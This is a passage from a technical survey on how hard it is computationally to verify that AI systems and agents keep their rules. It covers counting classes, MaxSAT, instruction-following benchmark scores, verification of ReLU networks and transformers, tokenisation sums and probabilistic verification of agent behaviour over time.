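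With n random bits, a gap can be as large as 2^n, but P needs only one squared factor for each power of two up to that size. The sum of the S values is a fraction u/v, which has the same sign as the product u·v. That product is the gap of a fast randomised procedure, because choosing at random which of two tests to run adds their gaps, and running both and accepting if the results agree multiplies them. Whether at least k of m rules pass is therefore a single majority question.

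Fortnow and Reingold, in *PP is Closed Under Truth-Table Reductions*, extended this to any quickly computable condition on the m verdicts, such as "exactly k pass", "an odd number pass" or "system A passes more rules than system B". They wrote the condition as a polynomial in the verdicts and approximated each verdict so closely that the total error stays below one half.

| Question about m rules | Each rule: never fails | Each rule: holds at least half the time |
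|---|---|---|
| Do at least k hold? | coNP | PP |
| Do at most k hold? | NP | PP |
| Do exactly k hold? | DP | PP |
| Does one system keep more than another? | P^NP[log] | PP |

The result applies only if the majority questions are fixed in advance or asked in a constant number of rounds. A binary search for the exact number of acceptable behaviours breaks this condition, because each question depends on the previous answer and the number of rounds grows with the number of variables. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* notes that PP presumably does not contain every problem that can be decided with such freely adaptive questions.

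### The average and the chance that all rules hold

By linearity of expectation, the average number of rules that a behaviour satisfies is the sum of the probabilities that each rule holds, however the failures overlap. If each probability is easy to compute, so is the average. For example, a clause with k different variables in a Boolean formula holds in a fraction 1 − 2^−k of all assignments, so one pass through the formula gives the average fraction of clauses that hold. But counting the assignments that satisfy all the clauses can be #P-complete.

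For F, the average share is 3/4, but both rules hold in only 1/2 of the cases because their failures never overlap. If the two rules failed independently, both would hold in 9/16 of the cases.

The chances for single rules still limit the chance that all hold. If rule i holds with probability p_i, the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_i)) ≤ Pr[all rules hold] ≤ min p_i.

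The lower bound holds because the share of cases in which at least one rule fails is at most the sum of the rules' violation rates. The upper bound holds because all the rules cannot be satisfied together more often than the rule that is satisfied least often. For F, the bounds are 1/2 and 3/4.

A system that keeps each of 20 rules in 99% of its behaviours keeps 19.8 rules on average. How often it keeps all 20 depends on how the failures overlap. It does so in 80% of behaviours if no two rules ever fail together, 81.8% (0.99^20) if failures are independent, and 99% if the same 1% of behaviours breaks every rule.

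If each of 20 rules holds 99% of the time, all of them hold together between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on how their failures overlap. If failures are independent, the figure is about 82%, close to the lower bound, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. With 100 such rules, the bounds are 0 and 99%, and independence gives 37%. Estimating the chance that at least one rule fails therefore requires information about how failures overlap, unless each rule is reliable enough that the overlap hardly matters. For example, if each of 20 rules holds 99.95% of the time, all of them hold together at least 99% of the time.

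### Rules that conflict

Sometimes no behaviour can keep every rule. Suppose the bank is short of staff and adds the rule "no transfers". If a customer has not passed the identity check, the rules now require the assistant to give them either the details or a transfer, but also forbid each of these. The assistant can therefore keep at most two of the three rules.

MaxSAT is the problem of finding the largest number of clauses that any one assignment satisfies. This maximum depends on the specification and not on a particular model, so it shows how much of a low score is unavoidable. Deciding whether some assignment satisfies at least k clauses is in NP, so binary search with an NP oracle finds the maximum. MaxSAT is NP-hard even with two literals per clause, although deciding whether all the clauses of such a formula can be satisfied together takes only polynomial time.

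If every clause in a formula has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Some assignment must do at least as well as the average, and an algorithm can find one by setting the variables one at a time, choosing the value that gives the higher average. For the unchecked customer, a random choice of x1 (details) and x2 (transfer) satisfies 3/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.75 rules on average. Setting x1 to false raises this to 2, while setting it to true lowers it to 1.5. The algorithm therefore sets x1 to false, meaning the details are withheld, and the result satisfies two rules whichever value x2 takes.

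No method can satisfy more than 7/8 of the clauses in every formula with three literals per clause. Three variables allow eight clauses with different patterns of negation, and every assignment violates exactly one of them. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that doing better than 7/8 is NP-hard even on formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. For any fixed δ > 0, his reduction turns an instance of SAT into a formula with three literals per clause. If the original is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies every clause of the new formula; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a 7/8 + δ share of them. A fast algorithm that guaranteed even 88% of the clauses whenever 100% was possible would therefore solve SAT quickly.

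Benchmarks that give a language model several instructions at once face the same problem, because a score means little if the instructions contradict each other. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) used a table of pairwise conflicts and checks on the required numbers of words and characters. Pairwise checks alone would miss the bank's conflict, because any two of its three rules are compatible. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept a task only if a strong model satisfied all of its instructions in at least one of eight attempts. A successful attempt is a short proof that the instructions are compatible, but eight failures do not prove that they conflict.

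### Accuracy per instruction and per prompt

Instruction-following benchmarks often report both the share of individual instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. IFEval established this practice in 2023. It has 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, *LIFT*, 2026). Leading models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a successor with unfamiliar types of instruction, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of types.

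The two figures differ widely on more recent benchmarks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 instructions. Mao and Chen tested seven models on 600 prompts, many with nested instructions, such as a word limit on one item of a list.

| Benchmark | Model | Single instructions kept | Prompts with all instructions kept |
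|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and Chen | GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 53.7% |
| Mao and Chen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | 42.8% |
| Mao and Chen | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 33.2% |
| Vasileva | GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Vasileva | Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| Vasileva | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash scores higher on keeping all of a prompt's instructions than on keeping individual instructions. This is possible because the individual-instruction score pools the instructions from all prompts, so prompts with more instructions weigh more. A model that keeps the only instruction in one prompt and none of the nine in another scores 50% by prompt and 10% by instruction. The benchmark's structure adds to the effect, because if a response lacks a required section, every instruction about that section counts as a failure.

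Llama 3.1 405B follows slightly more individual instructions than Gemini 3.1 Pro but completes less than a third as many prompts. Vasileva attributes such differences to how strongly each model's failures coincide. Pooling short and long prompts probably also explains part of this difference, because a model that does well on short prompts and badly on long ones gets a low score for individual instructions.

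Pooling also makes Vasileva's results for prompts with eight instructions harder to interpret. On these prompts, the 15 models together follow 40.7% of individual instructions but follow all eight in only 5.7% of cases. Vasileva describes the second figure as roughly a product of the single-instruction rates, yet 0.407^8 is only 0.08%. Differences between models can produce this gap even if each model's failures are independent. If one model follows each instruction 90% of the time and another follows none, their average is 45%. The first follows all eight instructions on 43% of prompts, so the two together do so on about 22%, whereas 0.45^8 is less than 0.2%. Vasileva's better evidence for near-independence is the correlation between pairs of failures within each model, which averages only 0.067.

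Xu and colleagues found a clearer departure from independence. The best of their 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfies every instruction on 48.4% of the tasks that a program can check, and the average across models is 25.1%. With three instructions, most models complete about a third as many tasks as with one. At that rate, a model that completes 41% of the single-instruction tasks would complete about 14% of the three-instruction tasks, compared with 7% if it satisfied each instruction independently. Task selection may explain part of the difference, since it removes combinations that a strong model could not satisfy.

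Some benchmarks report only the average share of instructions followed. Goldstein and colleagues ask models to write documents with up to 80 instructions and calculate the weighted share that each document follows. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 when each instruction applies to a particular section, and 0.71 when all of them apply to the whole document. If each document had 20 equally weighted instructions, a model could average 0.96 while following all of them in anywhere from 20% to 96% of its documents.

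## How the hardness carries over to neural networks and language models

A neural network can compute any Boolean formula, so a tool that answers questions about networks can also answer them about formulas. A typical network consists of units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add the results and a constant, and apply a simple function to the sum, most commonly the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses ReLU units to prove that deciding whether any input makes a network violate a requirement is NP-complete.

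### A formula built from ReLU units

Suppose each input is 0 or 1. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with the literals a, b and c becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)).

If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. If one, two or three literals are 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so it outputs 0 and y is 1 in each case. To combine the clauses with AND, the network adds their values. The total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds.

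For F = (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), this gives

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − x1) − x3) = 1 − ReLU(x1 − x3)

y = y1 + y2.

The assignment (1, 1, 0) gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so the output is 1. The assignment (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 2. Of the eight assignments, the four that satisfy F give an output of 2 and the other four give 1.

If the requirement is that the output stays below 2, an input violates it exactly when it satisfies F. For a formula with m clauses, the output has to stay below m, and deciding whether any input violates this requirement amounts to solving SAT, so the problem is NP-hard. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that it remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output and, separately, for networks whose weights and constants can take only one negative value, zero and one positive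 value.

NP-completeness also requires every violation to have a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed using the violating input itself. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that if inputs can be any real numbers, this argument leaves open that a violating input may have too many digits to write down. They instead use a list of whether each ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. With these signs fixed, every unit computes a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a violating input that fits the list or show that none does. It also follows that some violating input has a manageable number of digits, which closes the gap in the original argument.

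### Counting the violating inputs

An NP-completeness proof does not always carry over to counting, because the reduction might turn one satisfying assignment into several violations and another into just one. In the network for F, the violating inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments of F, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. Marzari and colleagues used this one-to-one match to prove that counting violating inputs is #P-complete. The problem is #P-hard because counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with three literals per clause is #P-complete, and it belongs to #P because running the network once is enough to check an input.

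Counting can be hard even for a network that has no ReLUs. As *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes, such a network computes only a linear function plus a constant, so linear programming can answer the usual verification questions in polynomial time. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and the requirement is a single upper limit on the output, finding a violation only requires setting each input with a positive weight to 1 and the others to 0, then checking whether the output exceeds the limit.

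Counting the violations, however, is #P-complete, because it means counting the ways to choose items whose total weight exceeds a limit, which is a form of the knapsack problem. With weights of 2, 3 and 4 and a limit of 5, three of the eight choices exceed the limit. The problem is hard only if the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, an algorithm can count the choices by going through the items one by one and keeping a table of how many choices give each total.

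*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result for language models. Computing the probability that a model's output passes a test, such as a classifier for toxic text, is intractable even if the test is a single neuron.

### Volumes instead of counts

Marzari and colleagues round inputs to machine precision, but in their hardness proof they restrict each input further, to 0 or 1. They say a finer division of the range would also work, but it changes the count unless the network is also changed.

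If the inputs to F's network can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the output is 2 whenever x1 + x2 is at least 1 and x3 is at least x1. This holds for one sixth of the cube's volume, although half of the assignments satisfy F. If each input can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, it holds for 10 of the 27 possible inputs. Setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause with two or three literals hold, so a network built from an unsatisfiable formula with such clauses would also have violations.

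The network therefore has to rule out intermediate values. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by adding, for each input x, the expression

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and requiring it to be between 0 and ε. This excludes nothing, because the expression is zero for every x between ε and 1 − ε. According to Sälzer and Lange, who offer a repair of their own, Katz and colleagues corrected the discretisation in a follow-up paper.

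One simple repair is to subtract x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the output for each input x. This term equals x up to one half and 1 − x above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. F's network then outputs 2 at exactly four points of the continuous cube, which are the satisfying assignments. This restores the count, but the set of violations now has zero volume for every formula, so its volume can't be used to find the count.

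To encode the count in a volume, the network can first round each input with two steep ReLUs:

r(x) = ReLU(k(x − ½) + ½) − ReLU(k(x − ½) − ½).

With k = 100, r(x) is 0 for x below 0.495 and 1 for x above 0.505. The network then applies the clause units for F to the rounded values, and we count any output above 1.5 as a violation. At most 3% of the cube has an input between 0.495 and 0.505, where rounding fails. The violating share of the volume is therefore between 0.47 and 0.53. The fraction of satisfying assignments must be a multiple of 1/8, so it can only be 4/8.

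The same argument works for n variables if k is about n × 2^(n+2). This number has only slightly more than n binary digits, so the description of the network stays short. A fast method for computing the violating volume exactly would therefore give a fast method for #SAT, so computing that volume is #P-hard. It isn't strictly #P-complete, because the answer is a volume rather than a count.

Computing exact volumes is also hard for a more general reason. A ReLU network divides its input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and computes a single linear function in each. *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) points out that computing the volume of even one polytope is #P-hard. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the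 regions is also #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer.

### A language model that stops when a formula holds

An autoregressive language model generates text one token at a time, so producing a sample is easy. But *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that computing how often the text has a given property can be #P-hard, even for a property as simple as having a certain length.

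The proof starts from a CNF formula with m variables and builds a model with five tokens: 0, 1, b0, b1 and an end-of-text token. The model chooses each of its first m tokens by a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. These tokens form an assignment, and each of the 2^m assignments has probability 2^−m. The model then checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula. If it does, the model generates the end-of-text token. If not, it generates b0 or b1 with equal probability, then the end-of-text token.

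At every step, the probabilities for the next token are quick to compute. The most demanding step is to check one assignment, which takes a single pass through the formula. The text has length m + 1, counting the ending token, exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Adding up the probabilities of these texts gives

Pr[length = m + 1] = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m.

Multiplying this probability by 2^m gives the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for computing the probability exactly would therefore solve #SAT, so the problem is #P-hard.

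For F, the model tosses three coins and produces a text of length 4 with probability 4/8. There are four such texts, each with probability 1/8, and one of them is "0 1 1" followed by the ending token. After "0 0 0", which violates F, the model adds b0 or b1 before ending, so each of the two resulting texts has probability 1/16.

Checking the specification here only requires counting tokens, so all the difficulty comes from the model. The formula could instead be moved into the specification. The model would then only toss m coins, and the specification would check whether the results satisfy the formula. The satisfying fraction is the same in both cases. Asking whether the model stops at length m + 1 at least half the time is Majority-SAT in another form, so the threshold question is PP-complete here too.

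Pachet and Roy used the model to show that finding the single most probable text is NP-hard too. For this purpose, the model includes a choice between b0 and b1, which halves the probability of each text that contains a violating assignment. The texts that contain satisfying assignments, if the formula has any, are therefore the most probable.

Their main interest was in constrained writing, such as generating a line of exactly twelve syllables. Suppose we want samples from F's model, but only those of length 4. If the first token is 0, the second has to be 1, because both satisfying assignments that begin with 0 continue with 1. But the model would choose 0 as the second token half the time. Correcting its probabilities token by token requires knowing how likely each continuation is to end at the right length, and these probabilities are #P-hard to compute. We can instead generate whole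 texts and discard those of the wrong length. This gives correct samples, but the average number of attempts rises from two for F to 2^100 for a formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment.

Other simple properties lead to the same difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, one could read this probability off directly. In an autoregressive model, it depends on all possible beginnings, whose number grows exponentially with the text's length.

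### The many tokenisations of one text

A specification usually tests the text a model produces, but the model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and different sequences can spell the same text. For example, the word "Tokens" can be split into "Tok" and "ens", or into "Tok", "en" and "s". Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 ways to split this word with the vocabulary of Llama 2, and more than 10^267 ways to split the abstract of their paper. The probability that the model produces a given text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it.

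Computing this sum is #P-hard. The proof represents each variable by the text "abc", which the vocabulary can split into "a" and "bc" (true) or "ab" and "c" (false). The full text joins these pieces and adds one "d" per clause. For F, it is "abcabcabcdd", and its eight tokenisations correspond to the eight assignments. The model gives each way of splitting the three "abc" pieces the same probability, 0.405^3, or about 0.066. It then generates each clause's "d" with probability 63/64 if the earlier tokens satisfy the clause, and at most 1/64 otherwise.

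Each satisfying assignment therefore adds slightly less than 0.066 to the sum, and every other assignment adds almost nothing. Dividing the sum by 0.066 gives a number between 3.8 and 4.1, which rounds to 4. For larger formulas, the model's probabilities for "d" are even closer to 0 and 1, so the errors always total less than one half.

Geh and colleagues used probabilities close to 0 and 1 because language models normally compute their probabilities with softmax, which cannot output exactly 0 or 1. Pachet and Roy's model does use exactly 0 and 1, but the same rounding argument would work for it.

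A tokeniser splits each text in one standard way, and Geh and colleagues found that in practice this tokenisation usually contributes almost all of the sum. They estimated the sum for texts from a question-answering dataset with three small models, and it was never meaningfully higher than the standard tokenisation's probability. Rare words can be exceptions. Under Google's model Gemma, the standard tokenisation of "Hypnopaturist" had only 0.04% of the word's total probability, while another tokenisation had 99.5%.

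### Transformers and texts of any length

Nearly all large language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer uses attention to take a weighted average of information from many positions. Theorists often study a simpler version with unique hard attention, which takes information only from the position with the highest score. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) defends this simplification partly on the grounds that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few positions.

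*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for transformers of this kind that accept or reject a text, deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. If accepting a text counts as a violation, this is the problem of deciding whether the transformer has any violation. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input. It provably contains problems outside P, so this result, unlike NP-hardness, rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

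The proof relies on counters. A small transformer can accept only texts that begin with

00 # 01 # 10 # 11 #

because at each "#" it can find the previous "#" and check that the number between them has gone up by one. With N binary digits instead of two, the text must contain 2^N blocks, but the size of the transformer only grows as a fixed power of N.

Each block also contains a symbol, so one run of the counter forms a row of 2^N symbols. The text can contain many rows. For each symbol, the transformer finds the most recent block with the same number, which is directly above it in the previous row, and checks that the two symbols fit together. It also checks neighbouring symbols within a row. With suitable rules, each row describes a computer's memory at one moment, and the next row has to describe it one step later. The transformer then accepts only a complete record of a successful computation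 that uses 2^N cells of memory.

Such a computation can be so long that the shortest text the transformer accepts has more than 2^(2^N) symbols, which is over 10^308 for N = 10. A violating text therefore cannot always serve as a short proof that a violation exists. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

The result holds even if the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Bergsträßer and colleagues did not prove it for softmax attention, which real language models use. They cite a 2026 proof by Sälzer and others that verification is undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) for softmax transformers whose numerical precision has no fixed limit.

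Both results depend on texts of unlimited length. If texts are limited to a length comparable to the size of the model, a violating text is again a short proof that a violation exists. Deciding whether there is a violating text is then in NP, and counting such texts is in #P.

### What the constructions assume

In all of these proofs, the network or model is part of the input and grows with the formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turned formulas into 96 ReLU networks to test verification software. Each network has one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, so a formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses requires 620 hidden units. Pachet and Roy likewise state that their theorem is meaningful only if the model is part of the input.

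Hardness results don't show that any particular trained model is hard to check. Sälzer and Lange showed that finding a violation takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because one can try every combination of positive and negative ReLU inputs. But the networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers use as a standard test, have 300 ReLUs each. That allows up to 2^300 combinations (about 10^90), which is far too many to try.

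A fixed language model could in principle receive the formula in its prompt. Suppose it could toss the coins, check the formula and end its reply early or late depending on the result, without errors and for prompts of any length. The probability of a short reply would then be #P-hard to compute from the prompt. But a real model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible prompts and the theorem again does not apply.

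Training may also never produce networks like these, whose weights researchers choose by hand. For example, some transformers can compute whether a text contains an odd or even number of ones, but *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* reports that transformers do not learn this in practice. It is not known whether transformers can learn the large counters in the EXPSPACE proof, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on learning such compact solutions as mixed. They suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot represent these counters and so may be easier to verify.

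None of the constructions makes it hard to estimate the satisfying fraction to within a fixed additive error. For Pachet and Roy's model, one can generate 10,000 texts and calculate the share that have length m + 1. This share is within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95% of the time, however many variables the formula has. The same method works for the ReLU networks by sampling random inputs, either 0/1 or continuous. For the transformers, one first has to choose a distribution over texts of manageable length, because the question of whether any text is accepted does not involve a distribution.

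Sampling estimates the tokenisation sum just as accurately, but the estimate is of little use. With 100 variables, the model produces the text "abcabc...ddd" with probability below one in a billion, however many assignments satisfy the formula. An estimate of zero is therefore well within an additive error of 0.01, but it gives no information about the number of satisfying assignments.

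## Behaviour over many steps and rules about sequences

Many rules for agents concern the order of events, such as "never send a document before it has approval". Computing how often an agent breaks such a rule is easy if the agent's situation is always one of a short list of states and a small automaton can check the rule. If either condition fails, the problem is as hard as those in the previous sections.

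### Solving for the probability

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current one. Suppose an agent has a document to send. At each step it obtains approval with probability 0.5, sends the document with probability 0.1 and waits with probability 0.4.

An automaton checks the rule by reading the events one at a time. It has three states: "pending", "approved" and "broken". It starts in "pending" and stays there while the agent waits. An approval moves it to "approved" and a send moves it to "broken", and it never leaves either state. The automaton is deterministic, meaning that from any state, each event leads to exactly one next state.

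Let v be the probability that the agent eventually breaks the rule, starting from "pending". It does so at once with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.4 it waits and faces the same situation again. Therefore

v = 0.1 + 0.4v,

which gives v = 1/6. For a limited number of steps, one can instead carry the probabilities forward:

| Steps taken | Pending | Approved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
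| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.78 | 0.156 |

If the agent itself has several states, there is one equation for each pair of an agent state and an automaton state. Suppose the agent becomes impatient after its first wait, and from then on obtains approval with probability 0.3, sends with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.4. The equations are v1 = 0.1 + 0.4·v2 for the patient agent and v2 = 0.3 + 0.4·v2 for the impatient one. The solution is v2 = 0.5 and v1 = 0.3.

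An agent with 1,000 states and a rule with three states would need at most 3,000 such equations, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995) prove in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* that the equations have a unique solution once the probability is set to zero in every state from which the event can no longer happen. Without this step, a state in which the agent waits forever would give the equation v = v, which is true for any number. The solution is exact, so it also settles the threshold question.

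### Environments too large to list

Descriptions of an agent's surroundings rarely list every state. They usually give a set of yes-or-no facts and the way each action changes them. Thirty such facts allow about a billion states. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given plan in such an environment reaches its goal with more than a required probability.

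The example has two facts: whether a moat exists and whether a sand castle exists. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without one. After two digs the moat exists with probability 3/4, so the plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times, stopping once the moat exists, and then builds succeeds with probability 0.46875 and digs 1.75 times on average.

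When each state is described by many facts, evaluating a plan is PP-complete, even for a plan with a single step. The proof uses an action that sets each variable of a Boolean formula by a coin toss, then records which clauses hold and whether all of them do. For F, this action reaches the goal "all clauses hold" with probability 4/8. The action's description is about as long as the formula, although the environment has exponentially many states.

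| Question | States listed one by one | States described by facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given plan without loops good enough? | Polynomial | PP-complete |
| Is a given plan with loops good enough? | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a good enough short plan without loops exist? | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Does a good enough short plan with loops exist? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

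PSPACE, which contains PP, is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Calculating the success probability of a plan with loops is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because the plan can simulate a computer by repeating one action that advances it by a single step. This is true even when nothing in the environment is random. The plan then succeeds with probability 0 or 1, so even an estimate within an additive error of 0.4 would show whether it succeeds. Random sampling does not help, because a single run can take exponentially many steps. The fast estimates for a fixed additive error therefore require behaviours short enough to simulate.

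A plan can also be hard to evaluate when the environment is small. Some plans leave the order of their steps partly open, for instance by requiring only that two digs come before any building. Littman and colleagues show that, even with a complete list of states, it is NP-complete to decide whether the best permitted order is good enough, coNP-complete to decide whether every permitted order is good enough, and PP-complete to decide whether the average over all permitted orders is high enough.

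### Rules written in temporal logic

Engineers often write rules about sequences in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to the usual AND, OR and NOT. The rule for the document agent is roughly "no send until approval". In LTL, "until" also requires that approval eventually comes, and this agent gets approval with probability 1 unless it sends first.

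A short formula can require a very large deterministic automaton. Suppose the agent handles 20 documents and may send each one only after it has been approved. The formula for this rule has 20 short parts joined by AND. The automaton needs a different state for each possible set of approved documents, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, such sets. In general, a formula of length n translates into an automaton whose size is exponential in n, but this automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that one event can lead to several next states. Making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again.

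Courcoubetis and Yannakakis avoid the second exponential by changing the Markov chain instead. Their method removes one temporal word at a time, starting with the innermost. For "no send until approval", it first solves the equations above to find the probability that the pending agent keeps the rule, which is 5/6. It then splits the pending state into two copies, the first for runs that will keep the rule and the second for runs that will break it, and adjusts the probabilities to match. In the first copy, the agent obtains approval with probability 0.5 / (5/6) = 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. In the second, it sends with probability 0.1 / (1/6) = 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4.

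The phrase "no send until approval" is now true in some states and false in others, so a longer formula that contains it has one fewer temporal word. Removing a temporal word at most doubles the number of states. Computing the exact probability therefore takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the chain. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis consider this acceptable because programs tend to be large and specifications short. Some exponential dependence on the formula's length is probably unavoidable, since even deciding whether the probability is exactly 1 is PSPACE-complete.

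The problem is much harder if someone else chooses some of the moves, such as a user who decides what to ask next after seeing everything so far. Deciding whether the rule holds with probability 1 whatever the user does is complete for doubly exponential time. Like the EXPSPACE result for transformers, this rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

### Sequences that count more than once

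A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence if at least one way of choosing its moves ends in an accepting state. For the 20 documents, an automaton that accepts the violations needs only about 40 states. It picks one document at the start and checks whether the agent sends that document too early. But if the agent sends three documents too early, three choices lead to acceptance. Adding up the accepting runs would count this sequence three times, and adding up their probabilities would overestimate the violation rate.

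Rivaud and Pachet (2018), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, give a short proof that this problem is computationally hard. They take a formula with two literals per clause and build an automaton that reads an assignment as a string of zeros and ones. The automaton picks a clause and checks whether the string makes both literals in that clause false, so it accepts exactly the assignments that violate the formula.

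For F, the branch for "x1 or x2" accepts 000 and 001, and the branch for "not x1 or x3" accepts 100 and 110, so the automaton has four accepting runs and accepts four strings. Adding the clause "x2 or x3", which every satisfying assignment of F satisfies, creates a third branch that accepts 000 and 100. The automaton then has six accepting runs but still accepts only four strings.

With n variables and K clauses, the automaton has only nK + 1 states. The number of satisfying assignments is 2^n minus the number of length-n strings the automaton accepts, and computing it is #P-complete by Valiant's theorem. Counting the accepted strings is therefore also #P-complete, although fast randomised algorithms can approximate the count. In a deterministic automaton, each string has exactly one run, so counting accepting runs step by step, as in the table for the document agent, gives the number of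 accepted strings in polynomial time.

Rules that require distant steps to match cause a similar difficulty. For example, a payment may have to equal the amount in an earlier approval. Checking one such pair requires storing one amount, but the number of combinations to track grows exponentially with the number of overlapping pairs. Rivaud and Pachet report that counting is #P-complete for Markov chains with arbitrary matching pairs. Counting takes polynomial time if each pair ends before the next begins, or if the pairs are nested like brackets.

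### Counting the sequences that satisfy a formula

Infinitely many sequences may satisfy a temporal formula, so researchers count only those made up of a finite beginning and a block that repeats forever, with a limit k on the combined length of these two parts. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014), in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic*, prove that counting these sequences is #P-complete if k is comparable to the size of the input. If the input gives k in binary, the beginning and block can be exponentially longer than the input, and the problem becomes complete for #PSPACE, the counting version of PSPACE. Both results hold even for formulas whose violations always show up after finitely many steps.

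The length of the sequences matters less if the formula is short. *Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2014) gives an algorithm for formulas of this kind whose running time grows linearly with k but doubly exponentially with the formula's length. The algorithm builds an automaton with exactly one accepting run for each sequence, so no sequence is counted twice. The alternative is to translate the problem into #SAT, but this needs a new set of variables for every step, and the counting programs of the time could handle at most about 1,000 to 10,000 variables.

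*The Density of Linear-time Properties* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) defines the density of a formula as the limit, as sequences grow longer, of the share of sequences that satisfy it. Suppose an agent must not send until after the step in which approval first arrives. At each step approval may or may not arrive and the agent may or may not send, with all four combinations equally likely. After the first step, the rule is permanently satisfied with probability 1/4, undecided with probability 1/4 and broken with probability 1/2. If it is undecided, the next step has the same probabilities, so the density d satisfies d = 1/4 + d/4, which gives d = 1/3.

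The density always exists for LTL formulas, and Finkbeiner and Torfah show how to compute it in exponential time. Polynomial time is enough if the specification is given as a deterministic automaton, or as any automaton with at most one accepting run per sequence. Íncer Romeo, Lohstroh and colleagues (2018) define a similar measure in *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic*. For formulas about a limited number of steps, they compute it with a program that counts satisfying assignments.

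The density describes the rule, not any particular agent, so the document agent can keep the rule in 5/6 of its runs even though the density is 1/3. But the density shows which rules need a time limit. A rule such as "never send at all" has density zero because every further step is another chance to break it. Similarly, if an agent has a fixed chance of breaking the rule at each step, its chance of keeping the rule approaches zero as the run gets longer. An agent that fails once in 10,000 steps on average gets through 10,000 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. For "never send before approval", the violation rate levels off because approval ends the risk.

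### Agents that depend on the whole history

A language-model agent chooses each action based on everything in its context, including instructions and results from many steps earlier. Treating each possible context as a state of a Markov chain would require a separate equation for each one, and with 100,000 different tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are about 10^500,000 full contexts. The model's weights describe this chain compactly, as the yes-or-no facts do for a planning environment. Pachet and Roy, whose #P-hardness proof used a model that checks a formula before stopping, distinguish Markov models with few states, which combine easily with an automaton, from autoregressive models, which generally have no small state that summarises their past.

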